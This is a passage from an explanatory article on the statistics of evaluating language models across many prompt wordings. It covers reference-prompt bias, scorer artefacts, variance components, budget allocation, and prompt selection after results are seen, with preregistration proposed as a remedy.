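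A large drop may have more to do with the reference prompt than with the changed wordings. With $K$ variants including the reference, the mean drop depends only on how far the reference score lies above the mean of all variants:

$$S(m,v_0) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{v \ne v_0} S(m,v) = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(S(m,v_0) - \bar{S}(m)\right)$$

Model C drops by 3.3 points on average from v0. It would drop by 12.2 points if v2 were the reference and gain 7.8 if v3 were, even though the ten scores and their spread are the same in each case. A mean drop close to zero is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the reference may just be an average wording for that model.

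Original wordings often do better than average. In a small test of OpenAI models by Mizrahi and colleagues, the original wording beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, while an ordinary wording would do so about half the time. They also found that for Alpaca-13B, the original scored more than one standard deviation above the average over all paraphrases in 7 of the 10 LMENTRY tasks. If the original were a random draw and scores were normally distributed, this would happen in only one or two. The original templates may be clearer than the generated ones, or more like the instructions the models saw in training.

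Choosing the reference by its score adds to the problem through regression to the mean, because part of a winning prompt's lead is usually luck that a new wording won't share. For *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type, kept the three that performed best, and measured the drop from those. If ten prompts have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best three lie on average about 3.2 points above the mean of all ten. A new prompt as good as the average of the ten would then appear to lose about 3.2 points. This selection probably accounts for some of the drops in *PromptRobust*, but it can't explain drops of 30% or more.

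The simplest protection is to fix the reference before seeing any scores. An evaluator who wants a tuned reference should measure the drop on fresh items, which removes the luck but keeps any real advantage. This comparison is right for a company that tunes its own prompt and wants to know how much the score drops when customers write theirs. Either way, the report should state where the reference ranks among the variants. In the invented table, v0 is the second-best wording for A, the third-best for C and tied for third for B, so all three drops partly reflect a favourable reference.

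### Published questions as the reference

Published benchmark questions may have a further advantage, because models may have seen them during training. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of almost every question in a set of about 53,000 from six multiple-choice benchmarks, keeping the answer options and their order the same. They ran 34 models on all six wordings of each question. For each model, they built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings at random for each question, and compared the model's scores on these versions with its score on the original.

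On MMLU, 28 models did better with the original wording than with the mixed versions, five did about the same and one did worse. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. These counts are good evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. With about 14,000 test questions, the random choices of wording almost cancel out, and by a rough calculation the 1,000 scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. A loss of half a point could therefore put a model among the 28. The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.54 for both the first and the last paraphrase, while the models' average with the original wording was about 0.59. This suggests a loss of around 5 points, if both averages cover the same questions and models.

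On average, the models' answers to 15% to 30% of the questions changed across the six wordings. The rankings were much more stable, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 between the original order and the order by median mixed score. The models' average accuracies ranged from 0.24 to 0.87, so most pairs were easy to rank.

Lunardi and colleagues also found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones changed their answers less often, which they say they can't fully explain. This is probably because some of these models' answers barely depend on the question. Six had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to chance, as would happen if they always chose the same option.

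Lunardi and colleagues conjecture that models had memorised some of the published questions, because more models tended to lose accuracy on the older benchmarks. The evidence is thin, since the correlation with release date was −0.33 over six benchmarks and was not significant. Faulty paraphrases would also lower the scores. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", but in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, models choose which of four endings best continues a text, so completing the text first can change which ending fits.

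An evaluator could separate these explanations by writing new questions that no model has seen and paraphrasing them by the same method. If the paraphrases lower scores by 5 points on the published questions and 4 points on comparable new ones, the paraphrasing itself probably accounts for about 4 points and memorisation for about 1. At a flip rate of 10%, detecting that 1-point difference would take about 15,700 questions in each set, twice as many as detecting a single 1-point drop, because the difference includes the sampling error of both estimates.

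## How much of the variation comes from the model, and how much from scoring and chance?

A model's score on a prompt variant can fall even when the new wording hasn't made the model worse at the task. The wording may lead the model to phrase a correct answer in a way the scorer doesn't recognise, or some answers may change by chance from one run to the next. Both effects widen the spread of scores, lower the worst-variant score and change the ranking.

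### How a scorer marks a correct answer wrong

Many evaluations of open models use log-likelihood scoring. The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. This works well if the model would have begun its answer with a letter.

Suppose instead that the template asks for an answer of the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows the instruction might assign first-token probabilities of 99% to "I", 0.3% to "A" and 0.2% to "B". The scorer then records A, even though the model would have gone on to write B.

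Other scoring methods apply a fixed rule to the text that the model writes. A common rule for short answers counts the words that the output shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years", an output of "Fifty years" gets only half the credit.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* audits small open-weight models with a scorer that reads only the first character of the output. On ARC-Challenge, the five main models had average accuracies between 70.5% and 89.7% under four of the wordings. The fifth wording asked for reasoning before the answer, and accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The outputs often began with a word such as "Let" or "First", which the scorer marked wrong whatever answer came later.

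The researchers then scored the same outputs in two other ways. A program that searched for phrases such as "Final answer: B" raised the average accuracy from 14.2% to 75.5%. Having each model add a single letter after its reasoning raised it to 80.8%. The other four wordings averaged 79.6%, so almost all of the drop came from the original scoring method.

The audit leaves this variant out of its measure of spread for that reason, but the variants it keeps may have the same problem. One of the models it tests is a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers. This model's reported spread on the film-review task SST-2 is 91.6 points, so its lowest accuracy can be at most 8.4%. A model that misunderstood the prompt and guessed between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, so the low score more likely comes from outputs that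 the scorer couldn't read. The audit's finding that larger models were not reliably steadier may therefore partly reflect which models' outputs began with the expected character.

### What happens under a better scorer

*Flaw or Artifact?* tests how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. The researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the results by the usual rules where these existed, using log-likelihood for the multiple-choice tests. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written response matched the correct answer.

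On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judging model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives a range of 17 points there, which can't be right, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can differ by at most a little over 2 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place.

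The rankings also became more stable. The table shows the mean Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Usual scoring | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
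| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 on GPQA Diamond under the judging model, but that figure covers all seven models, including three stronger ones that are easy to tell apart from the rest. Comparing it with 0.15 would mix the effect of the scorer with the effect of adding those three. For the other four models alone, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, perhaps because they had similar scores on the 198 hard questions.

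Nothing changed on MATH because the usual scorer already simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two are equivalent. A program that recognises the different forms of a correct answer can therefore be as reliable as a judging model.

The effect also appeared in an older model. With the judging model, Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Sclar and colleagues found large ranges for LLaMA-2 by comparing the probabilities of valid answers, so some of that variation may not have appeared in written responses.

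The paper concludes that much of the observed sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of evaluation. This is convincing for average scores, but individual answers still changed between prompts in the paper's human check. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table shows how often the 12 answers to a question were all correct or all wrong.

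| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All | 73% |

On GPQA Diamond, nearly half of the questions had at least one right and one wrong answer. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain these changes. The paper's statement that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness" is too strong. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the averages, so the changes matter less to someone comparing models than to someone relying on a single answer.

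### When an unreadable answer should count as wrong

If software has to read the output, a correct answer in the wrong format is still a failure. *WMIP* (2026), a test of how well models track changing information, asked for a single whole number and limited the output to 16 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0 of 30 items right under the original wording, and every response hit the limit. Under a casual wording, it got 27 right, and only three responses hit the limit.

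A score of 0 out of 30 is right for a company whose program expects a bare number, but the 27 is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether Sonnet 4.5 can do the task. A report can serve both by giving the overall accuracy and the share of outputs that the scorer could parse. Accuracy on the parsed outputs alone can mislead, because a model may break the format more often on difficult questions.

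The choice of scorer can also change the conclusions of a safety evaluation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. The open-ended version raised measured safety by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of whether models flatter users. On MMLU, a knowledge test, it lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scorer. Gringras also rescored some responses with a program that detects refusals by keywords. Using that program from the start would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

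A judging model has its own prompt, and Subasic and colleagues found that rewording it could change which model won. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports that when Gemma3 scored research papers, equivalent prompts produced scores that differed substantially in how well they matched the reference scores. Some prompts also led to long replies that were cut off before they reached a score.

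An evaluator can estimate what a change to the judge's prompt does. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models the probability that a judge gives answer $j$ a score of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ as

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the answer's quality, which is the same under every prompt. $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of reaching score $k$, and $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A typing error in the judge's prompt makes the judge stricter if it raises all the $\beta$ values, and makes the scores less informative if it lowers $\alpha$.

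### Separating the sources of variance

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. In an exam, these might be the pupils, the questions and the examiners. In a multi-prompt evaluation, they are the models, items, wordings, repeated runs and scorers, along with their interactions. Two sources interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a wording works well for model A but not for model B.

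Some of these sources matter much more than others when comparing two models:

| Source | Example | Effect on the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A question is hard for every model | None if both models answer the same items |
| Wording | A template lowers every model's score equally | None if both models get the same templates |
| Model and item | One model knows more chemistry | Shrinks with more items |
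| Model and wording | A template confuses only one model | Shrinks with more wordings |
| Repeated run | The same prompt produces a different answer | Shrinks with more calls of any kind |
| Model and scorer | The scorer misreads one model's style | Remains unless the evaluator changes or adds scorers |

Suppose that two models answer the same $n$ items under the same $K$ wordings, with $R$ runs of each combination and one fixed scorer. If the wordings and items are random samples, the variance of the difference between the models' average scores is

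$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_{mv}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{mvi}^2}{Kn} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KnR}\right)$$

In this formula, $\sigma_{mv}^2$ is the variance of the interaction between model and wording, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is the variance of the interaction between model and item, and $\sigma_{mvi}^2$ is the variance of the interaction among all three. The variance between repeated runs is $\sigma_e^2$. The factor of 2 appears because each model contributes its own errors.

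The $\sigma_{mv}^2$ term isn't divided by the number of items, $n$, so adding items doesn't reduce it. If the interaction between model and wording has a standard deviation of 3 points, then with a single wording the difference between two models has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{2 \times 3^2} \approx 4.2$ points, even with a million items. With ten wordings, this part of the error falls to 1.3 points.

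The paired standard errors in the previous section don't include this term, because they are for a comparison of two particular prompts, which treats the wordings as fixed. They are correct for that comparison but too small for a claim about wordings in general.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed results for 17 models run with six agent scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and treated each scaffold as a prompt variant. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a comparison of two models under one scaffold has an error of about 4.9 points from this source alone. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's wider intervals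 separate none. His estimate includes the effects of tools and software as well as wording, so it would probably be too high for paraphrases alone.

### Reliability depends on which models are compared

Many studies summarise these components as a generalizability coefficient. If $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the models' true average scores, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the expression in brackets above, the coefficient is

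$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

The coefficient is close to 1 when the differences between models are large compared with the errors. With one wording and unlimited items, only the interaction between model and wording remains in $\sigma_\delta^2$. If that interaction again has a standard deviation of 3 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the coefficient can't exceed $25/(25+9) \approx 0.74$. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the limit falls to 0.31, although the interaction is the same size.

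The coefficient is also hard to estimate with few models. Gringras tested six and obtained 0.251 for a composite safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which includes both useless and very reliable measurements. The error of a difference doesn't depend on $\sigma_m^2$, so evaluators can usually estimate it more precisely. Readers can also use it directly to judge how large a gap has to be to take seriously.

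### What recent studies estimate

Messing ran three models on 200 MMLU questions with four wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings. Variation between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the overall average, and all terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%.

These shares are specific to his design, which divides the wording terms by four. With one wording, the wording terms' share would be about 10%. That share would probably be larger on a longer test, because adding items reduces the item terms but not the main effect of wording.

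He left out a fifth wording, which had no instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the wording terms from 2.7% to 70%, which could have reversed the conclusion that wording hardly matters on this test. Leaving the fifth wording out is reasonable if the other prompts represent normal use, but a report should give the result both ways.

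The results differed for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, where language models judged 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall average. Rewording the judge's prompt had almost no consistent effect, but the interaction between judge and prompt accounted for 12.4% because the rewordings shifted different judges' scores in different directions. A study with one judge would have attributed that judge's shift to the wording itself.

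*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for the effect of prompts. The study added typing errors, extra characters and irrelevant context to prompts, and also paraphrased them. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in right and wrong results for most open-weight models, and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Their measure divides the variance of one model's results into two parts:

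$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\left(\bar{Y}_i\right)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}_i\left(\text{Var}_v(Y_{vi})\right)}_{\text{within items}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the model's average result on item $i$ across all versions of the prompt. The second term includes every change between right and wrong, even those that cancel out in the score, so the prompt share can be 50% even when scores are very stable.

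*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* uses what it calls the interaction fraction to separate changes that cancel out from those that move the score. This is the share of the variation within items left after subtracting the variation between the templates' average scores. It is close to 1 if nearly all changes cancel out, and 0 if one template is better or worse than another by the same amount on every item. When measuring sensitivity, the paper also leaves out items that a model gets wrong under every template, since a model that always fails would otherwise look stable.

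Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the share of variation they attribute to the prompt also includes chance differences between runs. They therefore describe it as an upper limit on the prompt's effect. The share also combines kinds of prompt changes that have very different effects. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst type of typing or spacing error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while the worst type of paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. For this model, the share would probably be much smaller if the prompts differed only by paraphrase.

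Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that judging models can limit reliability in the same way as a single wording. He collected about 350,000 judgements in which language models scored responses from 0 to 5. With one judge chosen from six current models, the coefficient on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, could not exceed 0.798 however many requests the evaluator used. On identical requests, switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

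In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied scores calculated from a model's internal activity to detect whether it recognises a test. Across four models and 36 pairs of contrasting prompts, the interaction between model and wording dominated, at 13.4 times the size of the interaction between model and item. Adding items could raise the coefficient only from 0.018 to 0.021, while adding wordings could raise it to 0.541. These aren't accuracy scores, so the sizes don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks.

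These components all measure consistency, not correctness. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate teaching from transcripts of maths lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in the error. Most of the error was common to all the models and prompts, so averaging over many of them could still give a precise but wrong answer.

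### Estimating the components

A crossed design with some repeated runs provides the necessary data. To estimate the variance between runs, $\sigma_e^2$, the evaluator runs the same prompts twice and halves the share of results that change between right and wrong. If 6% change, $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.03.

The evaluator then calculates the difference between two models under each wording, finds the variance of these differences, and halves it. In the invented table, the average over the three pairs of models is 29.4 squared points, or a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This still includes some chance variation, because each variant score comes from only 200 items. If $\sigma_{mvi}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are both 0.03, chance contributes $0.06/200 = 0.0003$, or 3 squared points. Subtracting this leaves an interaction standard deviation of about 5.1 points per model. Ten wordings give only a rough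 estimate, and this one depends heavily on v5.

Researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates all the components of the variation together. The data must include genuine repeats. Anand found that 99.8% of his repeated requests initially returned exact copies of earlier responses, because the service between him and the judging models had stored them, so the variance between runs appeared to be zero. Results can vary even at temperature 0. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure made accuracy at that setting vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

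### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that an evaluator can afford 2,000 calls for each model and has plenty of items. The interaction between model and wording has a standard deviation of 3 points, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is 0.06, and $\sigma_{mvi}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are both 0.03. These values are invented but plausible. The formula for the variance of a difference gives:

| Wordings | Items | Runs | Standard error of the difference (points) |
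|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 3.7 |

Repeating one wording ten times is the worst use of a fixed number of runs, because an extra run reduces only the variance between runs, while an extra wording or item reduces that variance by the same amount and also reduces other variance terms. Repeats are still needed to estimate $\sigma_e^2$, but a small pilot is usually enough. Averaging over many runs makes most sense when a benchmark has few items and the evaluator wants the score for one particular prompt.

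With one run per combination and a total of $B$ calls, the best number of wordings is about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{B\,\sigma_{mv}^2}{\sigma_{mi}^2}}$$

In the example, the best number of wordings is $\sqrt{2000 \times 0.0009/0.06} \approx 5.5$. If the interaction between model and wording were only 1 point, two wordings would be enough. If the benchmark has only 200 items, the evaluator should use all of them with ten wordings.

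These figures apply to crossed designs, not to the earlier design with one random wording per item.

Messing used the same approach on real data. On MMLU, he estimated the components from a pilot with 30 items, then used the budget on the other 170 items before adding wordings. At every budget, running one wording three times on each item gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. Running one wording once on each item worked well until the items ran out, and then its error stopped falling. Adding wordings eventually cut the remaining error by half, although that error was probably small, since the four wordings differed by only 1.4 points in average accuracy.

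On AILuminate, he compared possible designs with the usual one of 141 items, one judge prompt and one judge. Trading some items for more judges would reduce the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Using three prompts and three judges would reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats with the same three judges would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the usual cost.

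## What goes wrong when variants are made or chosen after the results are seen?

In the invented table, model A has the highest mean (79.0%), model B the highest minimum (75%) and model C the highest maximum (88%). An evaluator who picks the summary after seeing the scores can name any of the three as the winner without changing any results. Each choice is easy to defend because each summary suits some readers.

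An evaluator can also choose the reference prompt after seeing the results. The table shows how many points each model gains or loses on average when the evaluator switches from a given reference prompt to the other nine variants.

| Reference prompt | A | B | C | Apparently most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −3.3 | B |
| v3 | −1.1 | −1.7 | +7.8 | C |
| v5 | +21.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | A |

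### How results get into the variant set

Researchers have even more freedom in choosing the variants themselves. The crudest method is to run many and report only those that favour a particular model. A less obvious one is to discard a low-scoring paraphrase as "invalid". Suppose A's developer sees the 60% under v5, rereads v5 and finds it ambiguous. The developer may well be right, but nobody has reread v2, under which A did well. Judgements of validity also vary, and the two annotators in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues often disagreed about which BIG-bench Hard templates to reject. Someone who inspects only the variants that hurt a favoured model will often find an honest reason to drop one. In this example, dropping v5 is enough to move the 95% interval for A's lead over B entirely above zero.

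An evaluator can also keep generating variants until a model fails. If 2% of wordings make a model fail on a given request, a set of 20 random wordings contains at least one failure 33% of the time, and a set of 100 contains at least one 87% of the time. Two equally reliable models will look very different if the evaluator tries 100 wordings on one and stops at 20 on the other.

Building variants from one model's errors and then testing other models on them is also unfair. To see why, take each model's two lowest-scoring variants from the invented table and compare all three models on those:

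| Variants chosen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's two lowest (v5, v9) | 66.5 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| B's two lowest (v4, v8) | 84.0 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| C's two lowest (v3, v7) | 79.5 | 79.5 | 70.5 |

A model comes last on variants chosen because it failed on them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes the same problem with test items. The researchers kept the items that were harder for one model, then ranked other models on them. The ranking depended on which model was used as the filter, and the filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts optimised against ChatGPT, which would bias the results in GPT-4's favour.

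### How large a lead selection can create

Suppose that two models are equally good, and that the difference between their scores under any one variant is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$. An evaluator runs $K$ independent variants and keeps the $k$ that most favour the first model. If the differences are normally distributed, its expected lead is

$$E[\text{lead}] = \frac{\sigma}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} E[Z_{(j)}]$$

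where $Z_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For $K = 20$, the five largest draws average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75. Their mean is 1.21, so with a standard deviation of 3 points the expected lead is about 3.6 points. The table gives the result for other choices.

| Variants kept out of 20 | Expected lead (points) |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 |
| Best 19 | 0.3 |
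| Best 15 | 1.2 |
| Best 10 | 2.3 |
| Best 5 | 3.6 |
| Best 1 | 5.6 |

Dropping one awkward paraphrase therefore changes a mean over 20 variants only slightly, although it can change the minimum a lot. The leads are also smaller when the variants use the same items. For example, if the differences under any two variants have a correlation of 0.75, the lead from keeping the best five variants is halved to 1.8 points.

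Testing on new questions will remove the false lead if the 3 points come from luck with the original questions. But if they arise because some wordings really do suit the first model and others the second, the five chosen variants will show the same 3.6-point lead on any number of new questions. The evaluator would then need new wordings to discover that the models are equally good on average.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals don't correct this

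Suppose that the leads under the five chosen variants are close to their expected values, at 5.6, 4.2, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.2 points. Their mean is 3.6 and their standard deviation is 1.3, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 2.0 to 5.3 points. A reader would conclude that the first model is clearly better. But the calculation treats the five variants as a random draw, when selection has raised their mean and reduced their spread. Using the correct standard deviation of 3 points would widen the interval to between 1.0 and 6.3 points, which still excludes zero.

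Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on prompt tuning in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used two search methods to find good prompts for 11 open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. The highest score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on subject and search method. Adding a standard confidence interval didn't help, because the interval was centred on the same inflated score.

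Much of that gap, however, comes from real differences between prompts rather than luck. The reference value is an average over the shortlist that gives almost equal weight to prompts whose accuracies differ by a few points, so a prompt that is truly better than the rest will also score above it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly picks the best prompt on one part of the questions and scores it on the rest. The highest score on the full set exceeded this method's result by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a more reasonable estimate of the bias because the method isolates luck better.

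Picking the best of many models inflates the reported score in the same way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a leaderboard of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Two entries shared the top score of 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

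To estimate the inflation, Xu and colleagues draw random samples of tasks, each smaller than the full benchmark, and rank all the models on each sample. They measure how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark, average this over 5,000 samples, and scale the average down to allow for the smaller samples. In a check on real data, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator could use the same method for prompts, but would need the results for every candidate prompt.

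Outsiders usually don't have those results. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many undisclosed attempts there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the attempts were, because near-copies offer fewer chances of a high score by luck. Yang and Chen's example is the 27 versions of Llama 4 that Meta reportedly tested before one release. In their scenarios, testing 27 related versions increases the lead needed to be convincing by the same amount as testing 5 to 19 independent ones.

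Of 394 claims that one model beats the next-ranked one on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming that developers made no hidden attempts. One of the other three loses its support if the developer privately tried three or more versions. The method doesn't cover versions that a developer creates in response to benchmark results, and people usually tune prompts that way.

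### Choosing prompts on an embedding leaderboard

*One prompt is not enough* shows how choosing prompts by their results can change a ranking. The researchers tested six small embedding models on 11 tasks, such as search and classification, with 38 to 45 generated prompts per task. They ranked the models by the number of rivals each one beat, averaged over the tasks. They then re-ranked the models with one using its best prompt on every task and its rivals using either their default or their worst prompts. The table shows each model's average rank over 1,000 resamples of the tasks and prompts.

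| Model | All use defaults | Own best, rivals' defaults | Own best, rivals' worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Any of the six models can come first if its rivals use their worst prompts. The paper treats this as an upper limit, since a developer who submits a model to a public leaderboard controls only that model's prompt. The concern is more realistic when one company runs all the models for its own announcement.

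The middle column is closer to ordinary practice, and the changes there are modest. According to the paper's text, bge-large rises from fifth place to third and overtakes e5-large, but in the resampled ranks it moves much less and stays behind e5-large. The gains of the three bge models also have an innocent explanation. The leaderboard used their default prompt, an instruction for searching passages, even for tasks such as classifying tweets. Replacing it with a prompt that fits the task is reasonable, although choosing the best of about 40 prompts on the same test data still adds some luck.

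### Prompt-hacking

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare this kind of selection to p-hacking, where researchers adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant. Their paper is an opinion piece, without data, about researchers who use language models to analyse data. In it, "prompt-hacking" means tweaking prompts to get desirable outputs, and "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) means changing prompts until the results fit an existing hypothesis. Researchers can do either without bad intentions. Kosch and Feger recommend registering prompts in advance and keeping a full history of changes. Their main advice is to avoid language models for most data analysis, which isn't an option for a benchmark because the model is what is being studied.

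*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) gives an idea of how much freedom the choice of prompt allows. It examined studies in which language models label texts, for example as polite or hateful. In 96.3% of cases, at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion. With only the top models, the figure was 66.5%, but correct conclusions were also available in 95.1% of cases. The problem is therefore mainly that a researcher can choose between a wrong conclusion and a correct one.

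Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying factors such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have selected three models from different families that all showed the effect and presented them as a robustness check. Ten prompt variants can mislead in the same way if the evaluator chose them after seeing results.

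### Registering an analysis for the next model

In ordinary preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. This is less convincing with language models, because anyone can secretly query an existing model before writing the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers finalize their prompts using current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration.

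They tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. No one had changed their diet, so the second day should have had fewer about half the time. They ran 20 models with 11 set-ups that differed in prompt, temperature and batching. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They checked whether the same set-up produced a false result with the next model released.

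| Task | Hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice. They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model was Grok 4.20. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result with the model before it, six did not produce one with Grok 4.20.

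The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks because the threshold is low. An unbiased model has about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times out of 100. If every hack on this task had been luck, about 69% would have failed on the next model, which is close to what happened. The peer reviews provide better evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the reviews in batches of ten, it labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-written, but the next models to give valid answers with those set-ups labelled none.

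Committing in advance stops the researcher from reporting a lucky result. Waiting for a newer model without committing would not prevent this, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 set-ups. The delay is short, as a researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days.

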